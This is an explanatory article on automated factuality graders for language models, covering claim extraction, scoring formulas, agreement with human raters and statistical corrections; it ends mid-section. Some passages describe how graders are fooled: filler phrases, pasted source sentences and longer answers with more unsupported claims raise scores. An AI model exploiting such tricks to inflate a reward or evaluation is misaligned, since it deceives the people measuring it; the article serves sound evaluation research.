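# Human review and the limits of automated factuality scores

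## What is an automated factuality score?

An automated factuality score is a number that software computes to measure how much of an AI system's output is true or supported by some body of evidence. The systems being scored are language models, which learn from large amounts of text to produce answers word by word. Their false statements, often called hallucinations, tend to read as smoothly as their true ones. In *Factuality of Large Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) distinguish hallucination from factual error. If a summary adds a correct detail that is missing from the original document, the detail is a hallucination in the older sense of the word but not a factual error.

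The grader (also called a judge, evaluator or autorater) is the software that does the judging. It is usually a language model too, often one with web search. The main reason to use one is cost. For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) hired freelancers to check short machine-written biographies against Wikipedia. Each biography contained between 26 and 41 separate claims on average, depending on the system, and cost about $4 to check, so the 6,500 biographies they wanted to assess would have cost $26,000. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) put the automated version of the same check at about two cents per answer.

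### From an answer to a number

Most graders score a long answer by splitting it into claims, looking for evidence on each claim, labeling each one as supported or not, and averaging the labels. A claim, which some papers call an atomic fact, is one checkable statement from the answer. A sentence is too coarse a unit for a single label because it can mix supported and unsupported information, as 40% of ChatGPT's sentences did in Min and colleagues' data.

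Three methods set the pattern for automated factuality scores. FActScore came first, in 2023, and was tested on biographies. SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) applied the approach to a wider set of topics. VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) followed a few months later, prompted by dissatisfaction with both.

FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore differ most in how they extract claims. FActScore's extractor turns everything in an answer into claims, one sentence at a time. This produces fragments such as "His notable film credits include The Game," which don't identify the man. That does little harm if the grader already has the right Wikipedia page, but the fragment makes a poor search query. SAFE therefore adds a step that rewrites each claim to stand on its own, and another that drops claims irrelevant to the question. When Song and colleagues ran SAFE's extraction on five texts, the relevance check discarded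 11% of 211 claims, and more than half of the discarded claims were relevant. VeriScore's extractor processes each sentence along with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can fill in names and dates as it extracts claims. It extracts only verifiable claims, meaning descriptions of a single event or state in the real world, and skips advice, opinion, fiction and figures of speech. Human raters preferred VeriScore's lists of claims to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons.

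FActScore takes its evidence from passages on one Wikipedia page, the page about the biography's subject. SAFE runs five Google searches per claim by default. Zhao and colleagues timed it at 28 minutes per answer when the steps run one after another. VeriScore runs one Google search per claim, using the claim as the query, and keeps the titles and snippets of up to ten results.

In the labelling step, a language model judges whether each claim is supported. FActScore's basic version prompts the model with the retrieved passages, the claim and the question "True or False?" SAFE prompts it to judge the claim against its search results. VeriScore has the most explicit rule, which counts a claim as supported only if the search results back every part of it and contradict none. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" has three parts, so a wrong year would make the whole claim unsupported.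 FActScore limits each claim to one piece of information, so only the claim about the year would be marked unsupported. VeriScore's definitions separate contradicted claims from inconclusive ones, but its final score counts both as unsupported.

FActScore uses the simplest average, calculating the share of supported claims in each answer and then the mean over all answers, leaving out prompts that the system declined to answer. Every claim has equal weight, so an invented criminal conviction lowers the score as much as a wrong middle name does. SAFE and VeriScore also account for how many supported claims an answer contains.

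Current graders are based on these methods. For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI had its o3 model list the claims in each answer, then passed them in batches of ten to o3 with a browsing tool, which marked each one true, false or unsure. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source evaluation built on FActScore's procedure, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore with GPT-5 as the grader. *VeriFastScore*, by Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), differs most from the earlier methods. It uses a small model trained to extract and label all the claims in one pass, whereas VeriScore needs roughly 60 calls to models and search engines for a typical answer.

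### Three kinds of score

All the methods above measure support from the web or, in FActScore's case, from one large part of it. Other scores measure support from a supplied document or agreement with a reference answer.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) uses both of these alternatives. In the Grounding part of the benchmark, a model receives a document, such as a medical study or a legal analysis, and must summarise it or answer a question about it using only that document. Automated judges then check whether the response is consistent with the document. They don't search for other sources, and information from outside the document is irrelevant.

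Scores based on reference answers need no claim extraction either. The best-known example is SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions from Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. A typical question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Two people had to arrive at the same answer independently before a question entered the set. The grader compares the model's answer with the stored one and gives one of three labels:

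- **Correct:** the answer contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it.
- **Incorrect:** the answer contradicts the reference answer, even in a hedged way.
- **Not attempted:** the answer does not fully give the reference answer, but does not contradict it.

*SimpleQA Verified* (2025) revised the instructions to the grader and kept the three labels, and *Cortex* (2026) still uses them.

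Unattempted questions get their own label because a wrong answer is worse than an admission of ignorance, and plain accuracy scores them the same. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives an example from SimpleQA. The older o4-mini model answered 24% of questions correctly and gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22%, so o4-mini was slightly more accurate. But o4-mini got 75% wrong and declined 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 26% wrong and declined 52%.

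A good result on one kind of factuality score is weak evidence about another, so a claim about a model's "factuality" is unclear unless it specifies the ability measured. In the FACTS results from December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, at staying within a supplied document (74.2% to 69.0%). It scored lower on short questions answered from memory, where the grader checked answers against reference answers (63.2% to 76.4%).

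### Why "supported" is not the same as "true"

Min and colleagues score a claim by whether a named source supports it, without trying to settle whether the claim is true in general. A source can support a false claim or fail to support a true one.

A true claim can be labelled unsupported. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, which correctly said that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore labelled the claim unsupported because Flaherty's Wikipedia page does not mention it, although the film's page confirms it. Searching the web reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims against the search results that VeriScore retrieved. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8% and left 42% undecided. VeriScore has only two labels, so it would count 144 of these claims as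 unsupported, even though the evidence contradicted only nine. When the researchers searched further on 15 of the undecided claims, they confirmed one, found weak evidence against another and judged two too vague to check. An unsupported claim is therefore one for which the grader found insufficient evidence, so the share of unsupported claims is not an error rate.

False claims can also have support, because sources contain mistakes. Min and colleagues found a Wikipedia page that credited the film *Kick* with several awards for its debut director in one place and listed a single award in another. A grader that retrieved only the first passage would approve the error. Reference answers can have the same problem. History.com and Wikipedia give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve, and Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions have such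 a conflict or some other defect. When a grader checks a summary only against a supplied document, a summary that faithfully repeats the document's mistakes gets full marks.

### Precision, recall and F1@K

The share of supported claims has an obvious weakness as a measure of quality: an answer can score perfectly by saying one safe thing. SAFE introduced a correction, F1@K, which VeriScore took over. Let S be the number of supported claims in an answer, T the number of all its claims, and K the number of supported claims that a full answer ought to contain. Then

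$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

with F1@K set to zero when S is zero. P is the precision of the answer and R is its recall. F1@K is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two numbers.

If K = 20, an answer with 15 supported claims out of 20 has P = 15/20 = 0.75 and R = 15/20 = 0.75, so its F1@K is also 0.75. An answer consisting of one correct claim has a higher P, 1, but its R is only 1/20 = 0.05, so it scores lower overall, with an F1@K of 0.1/1.05, or about 0.10.

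F1@K can also reward longer answers. Suppose the first answer gains ten more claims, of which five are supported and five are not. Precision falls to 20/30, or 0.67, and recall rises to 1. F1@K goes up to 0.80, even though the answer now has twice as many unsupported claims. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the measure favours long answers and doubt that longer is always better.

The score also depends heavily on K. Song and colleagues set K separately for each type of prompt, using the median number of claims across the answers of all the models they compared. This was 26 for biographies and 11 for a collection of everyday ChatGPT conversations. A model's score can therefore change when models that make more claims are added to the comparison. Papers also define recall differently. Rajendhran and colleagues count every verifiable claim, supported or not, so their R is the smaller of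 1 and T/K. With K = 20, an answer with ten supported claims out of 20 gets an F1@K of 0.50 under VeriScore's formula and 0.67 under theirs. Figures from different papers can't be compared without first checking the formula.

### Claims, responses and systems

A grader's output can describe a single claim, a whole answer, or an AI system. Claim-level labels are the basis for the other two. A response-level verdict describes one answer, such as whether it contains any error. A system-level score is the average over many answers from one system, and is the figure the public usually sees.

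These levels can rank two systems differently even when the underlying labels are the same. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the GPT-5 release, reports two rates for each model: the share of claims with an error of any size, and the share of responses with at least one major error. o3 did slightly better than the older GPT-4o on the first rate, at 12.7% against 12.9%, but worse on the second, at 22.0% against 20.6%. Both gaps are small.

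The difference between a system's average score and the score of a single answer matters more to someone reading just one answer. If every claim had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the system's precision would be 95%, but 64% of 20-claim answers would contain at least one error. Real errors are less evenly spread. ChatGPT scored 58% overall on Min and colleagues' biographies, but its scores ranged from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure, so the average was a poor guide to any particular person's biography. Averaging also hides a grader's mistakes, since errors in opposite directions cancel out. Rajendhran and colleagues' fast grader correlated with VeriScore at 0.80 on individual answers and 0.94 on whole systems, where 1 would be perfect agreement. These correlations don't measure how well either grader matches careful human judgement.

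### What the scores are for

Developers use factuality scores to compare versions of a model and to report the results publicly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report it published with the model, compares GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI found substantially fewer errors in the new model. Public leaderboards such as FACTS compare models from several companies.

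The scores can also serve as a reward in training. A language model first learns to predict text, which makes it knowledgeable but not especially honest or helpful. Developers then train it further to behave as they intend, a process called alignment training. Some of this training uses worked examples of good conduct. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, the answer receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more likely. The reward can come from a person's rating, a second model that predicts such ratings, or an automated grader. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and used that score as a reward.

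Factuality scores can also be used to train language models. Wang and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Tian and colleagues trained models using scores from automatic fact-checkers, with promising results on biographies and medical questions. Slow scoring is a practical obstacle because training requires scores for many answers, and VeriScore takes around 100 seconds per answer. Rajendhran and colleagues built their faster grader partly to remove this obstacle.

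## How well do the scores match human judgement?

Researchers validate a grader by running it on claims or answers that people have already judged, using the human judgements as reference labels. At the claim level, they count how often the grader gives a claim the same label as people did. At the system level, they compare the grader's average score for an AI system with the human average. Agreement can differ widely between the two levels.

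### Claim labels and system scores

Min and colleagues tested FActScore at both levels. InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI (a system that searches the web before it answers) wrote biographies of 183 people, and the freelancers labelled the claims in them. Where two freelancers labelled the same biography, they agreed on 88% to 96% of claims, depending on the system. Several automated graders then labelled the same biographies.

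In the main result, the automated score came within two percentage points of the human score, but only with the best grader for each system, and picking that grader requires already having the human scores. For new systems, Min and colleagues recommended running two graders. One prompts ChatGPT with passages from Wikipedia. The other prompts a small LLaMA model in the same way, but accepts a claim only if a separate statistical check, based on how likely each word of the claim is, also accepts it.

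| System | Human score | LLaMA grader's score | ChatGPT grader's score | LLaMA grader's F1 on claims | ChatGPT grader's F1 on claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5 | 41.1 | 47.6 | 83.2 | 87.5 |
| ChatGPT | 58.3 | 58.7 | 65.1 | 70.5 | 80.2 |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5 | 61.6 | 72.3 | 53.3 | 65.8 |

The F1 columns show how well each grader spotted unsupported claims. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged claims that were unsupported and the share of unsupported claims that the grader flagged (its sensitivity). A perfect grader would score 100. F1 tends to fall as errors get rarer. For example, a rule that flagged every claim would score 71 on InstructGPT but only 31 on PerplexityAI.

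The ChatGPT grader was better at judging single claims for all three systems, yet the LLaMA grader came closer to the human score for two of them. This is because most of the ChatGPT grader's mistakes were to count unsupported claims as supported, which inflated the score. Suppose a text has 100 claims, of which 60 are supported. Grader A marks 10 of the 40 unsupported claims as supported and makes no other mistake, so its score is 70%. Grader B marks 15 unsupported claims as supported and 15 supported claims as unsupported. It makes three times as many mistakes, but they cancel out, so its score is exactly 60%.

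Users can't count on the grader's mistakes cancelling out. The LLaMA grader underestimated PerplexityAI's score by 9.9 points. It still ranked the three systems correctly, but it put PerplexityAI's lead over ChatGPT at 3 points instead of 13.

The ChatGPT grader was much less accurate without Wikipedia passages, giving InstructGPT a score of 82, almost double the human figure. When it had passages, most of its remaining mistakes came from retrieval. Min and colleagues examined 30 of its wrong labels and found that in 70% of them the passages contained no direct evidence either way. Some claims need a whole page to check, since no single passage will show that an actor did not appear in a film. The grader had the right passage and still misjudged the claim in only one of the 30 cases. The LLaMA model also tended to accept plausible guesses. Before the statistical check was added, it accepted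 the claim that the architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of his name, although Wikipedia describes him as Canadian.

### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

FActScore's test covered one kind of text. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, used a much broader collection, LLM-AggreFact, which combines 11 datasets of claims paired with source documents. The claims come from summaries, answers to questions and Wikipedia articles, and people have labelled whether the document fully supports each one. The researchers split one dataset into its four parts, making 14 datasets in total, and ran five graders on them. The graders were two general OpenAI models (GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo) and three smaller models trained for the task (Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, MiniCheck-FlanT5 and MiniCheck-RoBERTa).

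LLM-AggreFact ranks graders by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of real errors that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of correct claims that it leaves unflagged. Random guessing scores 50%. Plain accuracy would be misleading because a grader that approved everything would score 95% on a dataset with 5% errors.

The graders Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and GPT-4-turbo had similar average scores (77.4% and 76.2%) but flagged different claims. On five of the 14 datasets, they agreed on fewer than half of the claims that at least one flagged. A developer who reads the flagged claims to learn what a system gets wrong could therefore draw different conclusions depending on the grader.

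Balanced accuracy also doesn't show which type of mistake a model makes. On TofuEval-MediaSum, a set of dialogue summaries, GPT-4-turbo and MiniCheck-RoBERTa both scored about 69%. GPT-4-turbo missed 59% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 4% of the supported ones, while MiniCheck-RoBERTa missed 37% and wrongly flagged 25%. Someone about to rely on a summary would therefore get little reassurance from GPT-4-turbo finding nothing wrong with it.

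The balance between sensitivity and specificity also varies by dataset. On ExpertQA, which contains answers to questions written by specialists, GPT-4-turbo caught 53% of unsupported claims and accepted 68% of supported ones. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's figures were nearly the reverse. Overall, sensitivity was lower, trailing specificity by more than ten points on nine of the 14 datasets.

### Error rates for whole systems

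These mistakes also distort estimates for whole systems. For one system in TofuEval-MediaSum, people found 19.2% of claims unsupported. GPT-4-turbo's estimate was 6.3% (12.9 points too low), and MiniCheck-RoBERTa's was 31.4% (12.2 points too high).

The discrepancy is larger at the response level, because one unsupported claim fails the whole summary. People found at least one unsupported claim in 49% of that system's summaries. GPT-4-turbo flagged one in 19% of them, 29.8 points below the human figure, and MiniCheck-RoBERTa flagged one in 79%, 29.8 points above it.

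These were GPT-4-turbo's worst underestimates on that dataset, and other graders did far worse elsewhere. In a test of turning structured Yelp data into text, people found 3.5% of GPT-4's claims unsupported, while MiniCheck-FlanT5 estimated 57.7%. The direction of the error is also hard to predict. GPT-4-turbo underestimated the error rate of every system on TofuEval-MediaSum and overestimated every one on RAGTruth-MARCO, a set of long answers to questions. A grader's estimate of the error rate on new material therefore needs to be compared with a hand-checked sample, which can also be used to correct the estimate.

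### Rankings of systems

Ranking systems is easier than estimating their error rates, because a bias that affects all systems equally leaves their order unchanged. Godbole and Jia examined this on eight datasets. For each pair of systems, they tested whether the difference in error rates was statistically significant using the human labels and again using the grader's. As graders, GPT-4-turbo got 26% of pairs wrong on average and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B got 20%.

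"Wrong" means that the grader's scores showed a significant difference where the human labels showed none, or showed none where the human labels showed one. Godbole and Jia write that no grader reversed a significant difference by scoring the worse system higher, but their appendix contains a single reversal, by MiniCheck-RoBERTa on RAGTruth-MARCO.

The appendix tables cover 93 pairs, and the human labels showed a significant difference in 47 of them. GPT-4-turbo gave the same winner in 37 of those and no significant difference in the other ten. It also gave a significant difference in 14 of the 46 pairs where the human labels showed none.

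This supports using graders to compare systems. A grader does the most harm to someone choosing between two systems when it favours the one that makes more errors, and that almost never happened. A false difference between two similar systems does less harm because either would do, although a developer could mistake it for progress. When a grader checks single claims, every mistake matters because it either approves an unsupported claim or flags a supported one.

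The evidence is limited because no dataset covered more than six systems, and many of the systems had similar error rates. The bias was also not always equal across systems. On RAGTruth-MARCO, GPT-4-turbo overestimated GPT-4's error rate by 2.6 points and that of Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta, by 17.4 points. A grader that overestimates error rates more for some systems than for others can exaggerate a real difference or produce a false one.

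### What misleads a grader

Some of the unevenness comes from wording. Godbole and Jia measured how many of a claim's two-word sequences also appeared in the source document. When an unsupported claim shared most of its wording with the document, the graders caught it only about half the time in summaries and long answers. They can therefore easily miss a copied sentence with one altered detail. Graders also wrongly flagged supported claims more often when the wording was new, so a system that paraphrases well can score lower than one that copies.

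Long documents cause a different problem because some graders can read only a short stretch of text at once. These graders split the document into chunks and accept a claim if any chunk supports it, so they may reject a claim that combines facts from the beginning and the end. To isolate this effect, Godbole and Jia ran Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B both on full documents and on chunks of about 500 words or word fragments. On the longer documents in WiCE, a dataset of claims from Wikipedia, chunking reduced the share of supported claims that the grader recognised from 84% to 63%. This bias penalises summaries for combining information from distant parts of a document, which good summaries often do.

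Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested how far graders depend on surface features. They trained a small neural network to predict the human labels from features such as word overlap. They counted summaries as easy if the network labelled them correctly with high confidence, and as hard if it was confidently wrong. All six graders, which ranged from older specialised models to GPT-4o-mini with a prompt, did best on the easy summaries and worse on the hard ones. Some of the drop could be due to mistakes in the human labels, since mislabelled summaries would tend to end up in the hard group.

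Ramprasad and Wallace also collected faulty summaries that people had corrected with small edits, and had GPT-4 produce other versions that changed only the wording. A sound grader should raise its score for a correction and barely change it for a rewording. QuestEval, the oldest type of grader in the study, did not respond meaningfully to corrections. Most of the others, apart from GPT-4o-mini, scored a faulty summary much higher when a random sentence from the source was added, often by as much as when the error was fixed. MiniCheck and another specialised model, UniEval, were sensitive to negation. Their scores often dropped when a sentence was changed from saying someone "mistakenly believed" something to saying they "did not realize" the opposite.

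Empty phrases also raised scores. Ramprasad and Wallace took existing summaries and added either the words "the document discusses" or a sentence saying that the summary matched the document. Scores from four of the six graders rose by 0.1 to 0.15 points, about as much as they did after a real correction. The increase was often larger than the gap in scores between summaries from large and small language models. In one example, MiniCheck's score for the claim that water has "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49.

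These tricks affected GPT-4o-mini least, but it sometimes relied on what it learned in training instead of the document. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it Wikipedia articles altered to contradict real facts, each with two summaries, one that repeated the altered article and one that was true but unsupported by it. GPT-4o-mini scored the unsupported summary higher in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the articles were accurate. The effect is small, but it matters for fiction and for facts that have changed since the model was trained.

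### Newer graders

These graders date from 2024 or earlier, and progress on LLM-AggreFact has been slow since then. The fact-checking system in *GauntletScore* (2026) performs about as well as the best published systems. It averages 79.5% balanced accuracy, roughly two points above Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B. Its results range from 91% on the easiest dataset to 60% on ExpertQA, where GPT-4-turbo had already scored 61%. Faulty human labels may partly explain why scores on ExpertQA have not improved.

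Other tasks suit graders better. When a reference answer exists, the grader only has to compare two short texts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that a GPT-5 grader and a Gemini 2.5 Pro grader agreed on 98.2% of 4,160 short answers, though they could still share mistakes. Graders have also been checked against humans on answers based on supplied documents. In three experiments with *ragR* (2026), a software package for building and testing systems that answer from documents, automated labels for whether answers stuck to the documents matched human labels 90% to 93% of the time. The two human annotators agreed with each other slightly more often.

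A grader's agreement with people means less when those people disagree with each other. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), the small model gpt-5-nano agreed with two graduate students on 76.5% and 77.0% of 200 claims from the FActScore data. The students agreed with each other on 73.0%, so the model appeared to do as well as a person. But the fact-checkers hired by Min and colleagues agreed on 88% to 96% of similar claims. A grader can match two people who often disagree and still be less reliable than a careful checker. To show that a grader is better than people, researchers would need a more reliable judgement of the disputed claims.

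In newer work, automated scores also match human judgement better for whole systems than for single texts. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compares automated scores for long research reports with experts' preferences. The correlation was 0.40 for whole systems and 0.25 for individual reports, or 0.36 for reports on which the experts agreed. These scores cover overall quality, so they are only indirect evidence about factuality.

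The clearest improvement is in finding evidence. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 11 language models to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media, such as whether calling an ambulance is free. Three professional annotators checked each claim in the answers against a fixed set of web pages, at about $7.50 per claim. The researchers then had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and four small open models label 1,738 of the claims as supported, refuted or undecided. They scored each model by its average F1 over the three labels, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets about 0.31.

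When the researchers supplied the passage that settled the claim, all six models scored between 0.69 and 0.77. When the models had to find that passage among up to ten pages, GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 still scored about 0.70, but the weakest open model fell to 0.46. With no evidence, GPT-5.1 scored 0.55 and Sonnet 5 scored 0.60. The larger models' main advantage was therefore in selecting evidence, although they did not have to search the web for it in this test.

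The text around a claim also had less effect on the large models' labels. Given the supporting passage, one open model labelled 54% of claims as supported. When Niwa and colleagues added the original question and the full answer to its prompt, that share rose to 93%, even though the instructions were to judge only the claim. The labels from GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 changed far less.

All six models were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary claims, although the gap was statistically significant for only three. Sonnet 5 correctly labelled 67% of the direct answers and 77% of the supplementary claims. There were about two and a half times as many supplementary claims as direct answers, so an overall average mostly reflects the claims that matter less to the person asking.

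Current graders can also be too strict. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) altered about 60% of the claims in a long report with web citations, for example by changing dates or swapping cause and effect. One altered claim called the Taylor series a finite sum, although the cited textbook describes it as infinite. Eight graders, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5-mini, judged whether each cited page supported its claim. They rejected about 86% of the most subtly altered claims and nearly all of the blatant ones, but they also rejected 18% to 47% of the claims that the cited page did support. The most expensive grader cost 49 times as much as the cheapest, and price did not predict accuracy.

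That many false alarms would be a serious problem in a mostly accurate text. If 90 out of 100 claims were supported, graders with these rates would flag between 16 and 42 correct claims, along with most of the ten unsupported ones. The rates may differ for ordinary texts, because Leung and colleagues used a single report in which only 18% of the citations supported their claims. Six language models drafted the reference labels, and a person then reviewed them all. Two of the six were also among the graders being tested. When the six models disagreed about whether a page supported a claim, none matched the reviewer's final decision more than 67% of the time.

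## When can a score be trusted to compare systems?

When a grader's bias affects two systems equally, its scores still rank them in the right order. Simple arithmetic is enough to work out how unequal the bias must be to reverse that order, and how many human labels are needed to correct the scores.

### From true errors to flagged errors

Let $\theta$ be a system's true error rate, meaning the share of its claims that are wrong. Write $se$ for the grader's sensitivity and $sp$ for its specificity. The grader flags a share $se$ of the wrong claims and, by mistake, a share $1 - sp$ of the correct ones. The apparent error rate $p$, the share of all claims that it flags, is therefore

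$$p = se \cdot \theta + (1 - sp)(1 - \theta)$$

Suppose System A gets 10% of its claims wrong, System B gets 6% wrong, and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. Out of 1,000 claims from System A, the grader flags 80 of the 100 wrong ones and 45 of the 900 correct ones, so the apparent error rate is 12.5%. Out of 1,000 claims from System B, it flags 48 of the 60 wrong ones and 47 of the 940 correct ones, so the apparent error rate is 9.5%. System B still scores better, but the measured gap is 3 percentage points, while the true gap is 4.

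Subtracting one system's formula from the other's shows why:

$$p_A - p_B = (se + sp - 1)(\theta_A - \theta_B)$$

The factor $se + sp - 1$ is Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one that flags at random, and 0.75 here. If J is positive and the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity for both systems, their order can't change. A low J only shrinks the gap between their scores, which makes it harder to tell from chance variation.

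A grader can rank two systems correctly even when both of their scores are wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect grader overestimates rates on one side of a certain value and underestimates them on the other. The grader in this example overestimates error rates below 20% and underestimates those above.

Now suppose System B paraphrases its sources more than System A does, and the grader's specificity on its claims falls to 0.90.

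| System | True error rate | Specificity | Wrong claims flagged, per 1,000 | Correct claims flagged, per 1,000 | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.95 | 80 | 45 | 12.5% |
| B | 6% | 0.95 | 48 | 47 | 9.5% |
| B, paraphrasing more | 6% | 0.90 | 48 | 94 | 14.2% |

System B now looks worse than System A, although it makes far fewer errors. A drop of less than five points is enough to cause this, because the order reverses once specificity on System B falls below about 0.92. A difference in sensitivity would have to be much larger to reverse the order. The grader would have to miss more than half of System A's errors while still catching 80% of System B's. False alarms matter more because most claims are correct, so a small change in the false alarm rate affects many claims.

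Differences in specificity of this size are plausible. Godbole and Jia found that graders wrongly flag supported claims more often when the wording is new. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) found in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* that extra detail can have a similar effect. They collected 900 answers from three language models to questions that came with short reference answers. People marked an answer as wrong only if it contradicted the reference or included a false specific detail. Some automated graders had stricter instructions to flag anything the reference did not support, even if it was true.

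Graders given the strict instructions raised mostly false alarms. Asking them instead about factual correctness improved agreement with the human labels for most combinations of grader and model. Under the strict instructions, a system that adds correct details that weren't requested would tend to score worse than a terse system with no more knowledge.

### High agreement and wrong rankings

A score that usually agrees with people can still rank two systems in the wrong order. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024), Dorner, Nastl and Hardt had language models grade answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, using the grader's own answers as the key. Llama-3-70B answers 79% of the questions correctly, but grading with its answers put the ten best models badly out of order.

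The problem is clearest with yes-or-no questions. Suppose two systems both correctly answer every question the grader gets right, and one of them also correctly answers some questions the grader gets wrong. The grader marks the better system down for each of those additional correct answers.

Dorner and colleagues also worked out how much agreement a correct ranking needs in the worst case. If a grader agrees with the true labels on a share $r$ of answers, its score for a system can be off by up to $1 - r$ in either direction. Agreement alone therefore guarantees the right order only when two systems differ by more than $2(1 - r)$. At 95% agreement, the gap must be more than 10 percentage points, but the best systems often differ by one or two.

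This limits what agreement can prove, but actual graders often do better. The graders that Godbole and Jia tested almost never reversed a significant difference. They also had source documents to check claims against, while the MMLU graders had only their own knowledge.

### Why a good average does not clear one answer

Suppose the same grader, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, checks 10,000 claims from a better system that gets only 1% of its claims wrong. It flags 80 of the 100 wrong claims and 495 of the 9,900 correct ones. Only 80 of the 575 flags, or about 14%, point to a real error. Deleting every flagged claim would remove about six correct claims for each wrong one and leave 20 errors.

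Content moderation has the same problem because violations are rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. If that share is 0.1% and the language model labeling the content wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable content, about half of its flags are false. The team therefore writes the model's instructions mainly to limit false alarms, and it checks the labels before trusting a sudden rise in the measured share.

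Confirming that a whole answer is free of errors is harder than confirming a single claim. If 2% of a system's claims are wrong and errors are independent, about 33% of its 20-claim answers contain at least one error. The grader flags at least one claim in 74% of all 20-claim answers, and a flag raises the chance that an answer contains an error only from 33% to 42%. The absence of a flag is more informative, but 8% of unflagged answers still contain an error.

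The average for the same system can be easy to correct. The grader flags 6.5% of the claims, and anyone who knows its sensitivity and specificity can calculate the true rate of 2%. But this calculation doesn't show which flags are false or which answers contain errors the grader missed.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Solving the formula for $\theta$ gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

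$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + sp - 1}{se + sp - 1}$$

For System A, this gives (0.125 + 0.95 − 1)/0.75 = 0.10, the true rate. For the version of System B that paraphrases more, it gives (0.142 + 0.90 − 1)/0.70 = 0.06, also the true rate.

Sensitivity and specificity are normally unknown, so developers estimate them from a calibration set, a sample of claims that both people and the grader have labelled. The two rates can differ between systems, so a developer who measures them on one system and applies them to every other can rank the systems wrongly. If a developer calibrates the grader on System A and uses the same specificity of 0.95 for System B, System B's corrected error rate is 12.3%. The correction then widens System A's lead from 1.7 points to 2.3, even though System A is the worse system.

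In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), an automated grader reversed the ranking of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Gemma was more accurate by 4.8 points, but the raw scores from Mistral Large, the grader, put it 12.7 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction with shared calibration increased that deficit to 33 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 to 49 points.

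The grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers (J = 0.09, close to random flagging) than Qwen's (J = 0.38). The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies any mismatch in calibration. Calibrating separately for each system removed the confident wrong answer, but the resulting interval, from −64 to +53 points, was too wide to be useful.

The mathematics questions looked safer because the grader's J was moderate for both models, and the difference between the two J values could have been due to chance. The models were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. So when two systems are close in accuracy, passing a calibration check is not enough to justify sharing the calibration between them.

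### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, a newer method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the grader's average without using sensitivity and specificity. It subtracts the human average from the grader's average on a small random sample, then subtracts that difference from the grader's average on a much larger set.

Suppose a grader flags 12.5% of 10,000 claims. People check another 400 claims drawn at random from the same system's answers and find 43 errors, or 10.75%. The grader flags 52 of the same 400, or 13%. The grader's rate is 2.25 points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate for the system is 12.5 − 2.25 = 10.25%.

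The human labels alone would have given an estimate of 10.75%. The large set improves this estimate because the grader flags a slightly higher share of the sample than of the other claims, so the sample probably has a slightly higher error rate.

A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the grader gets:

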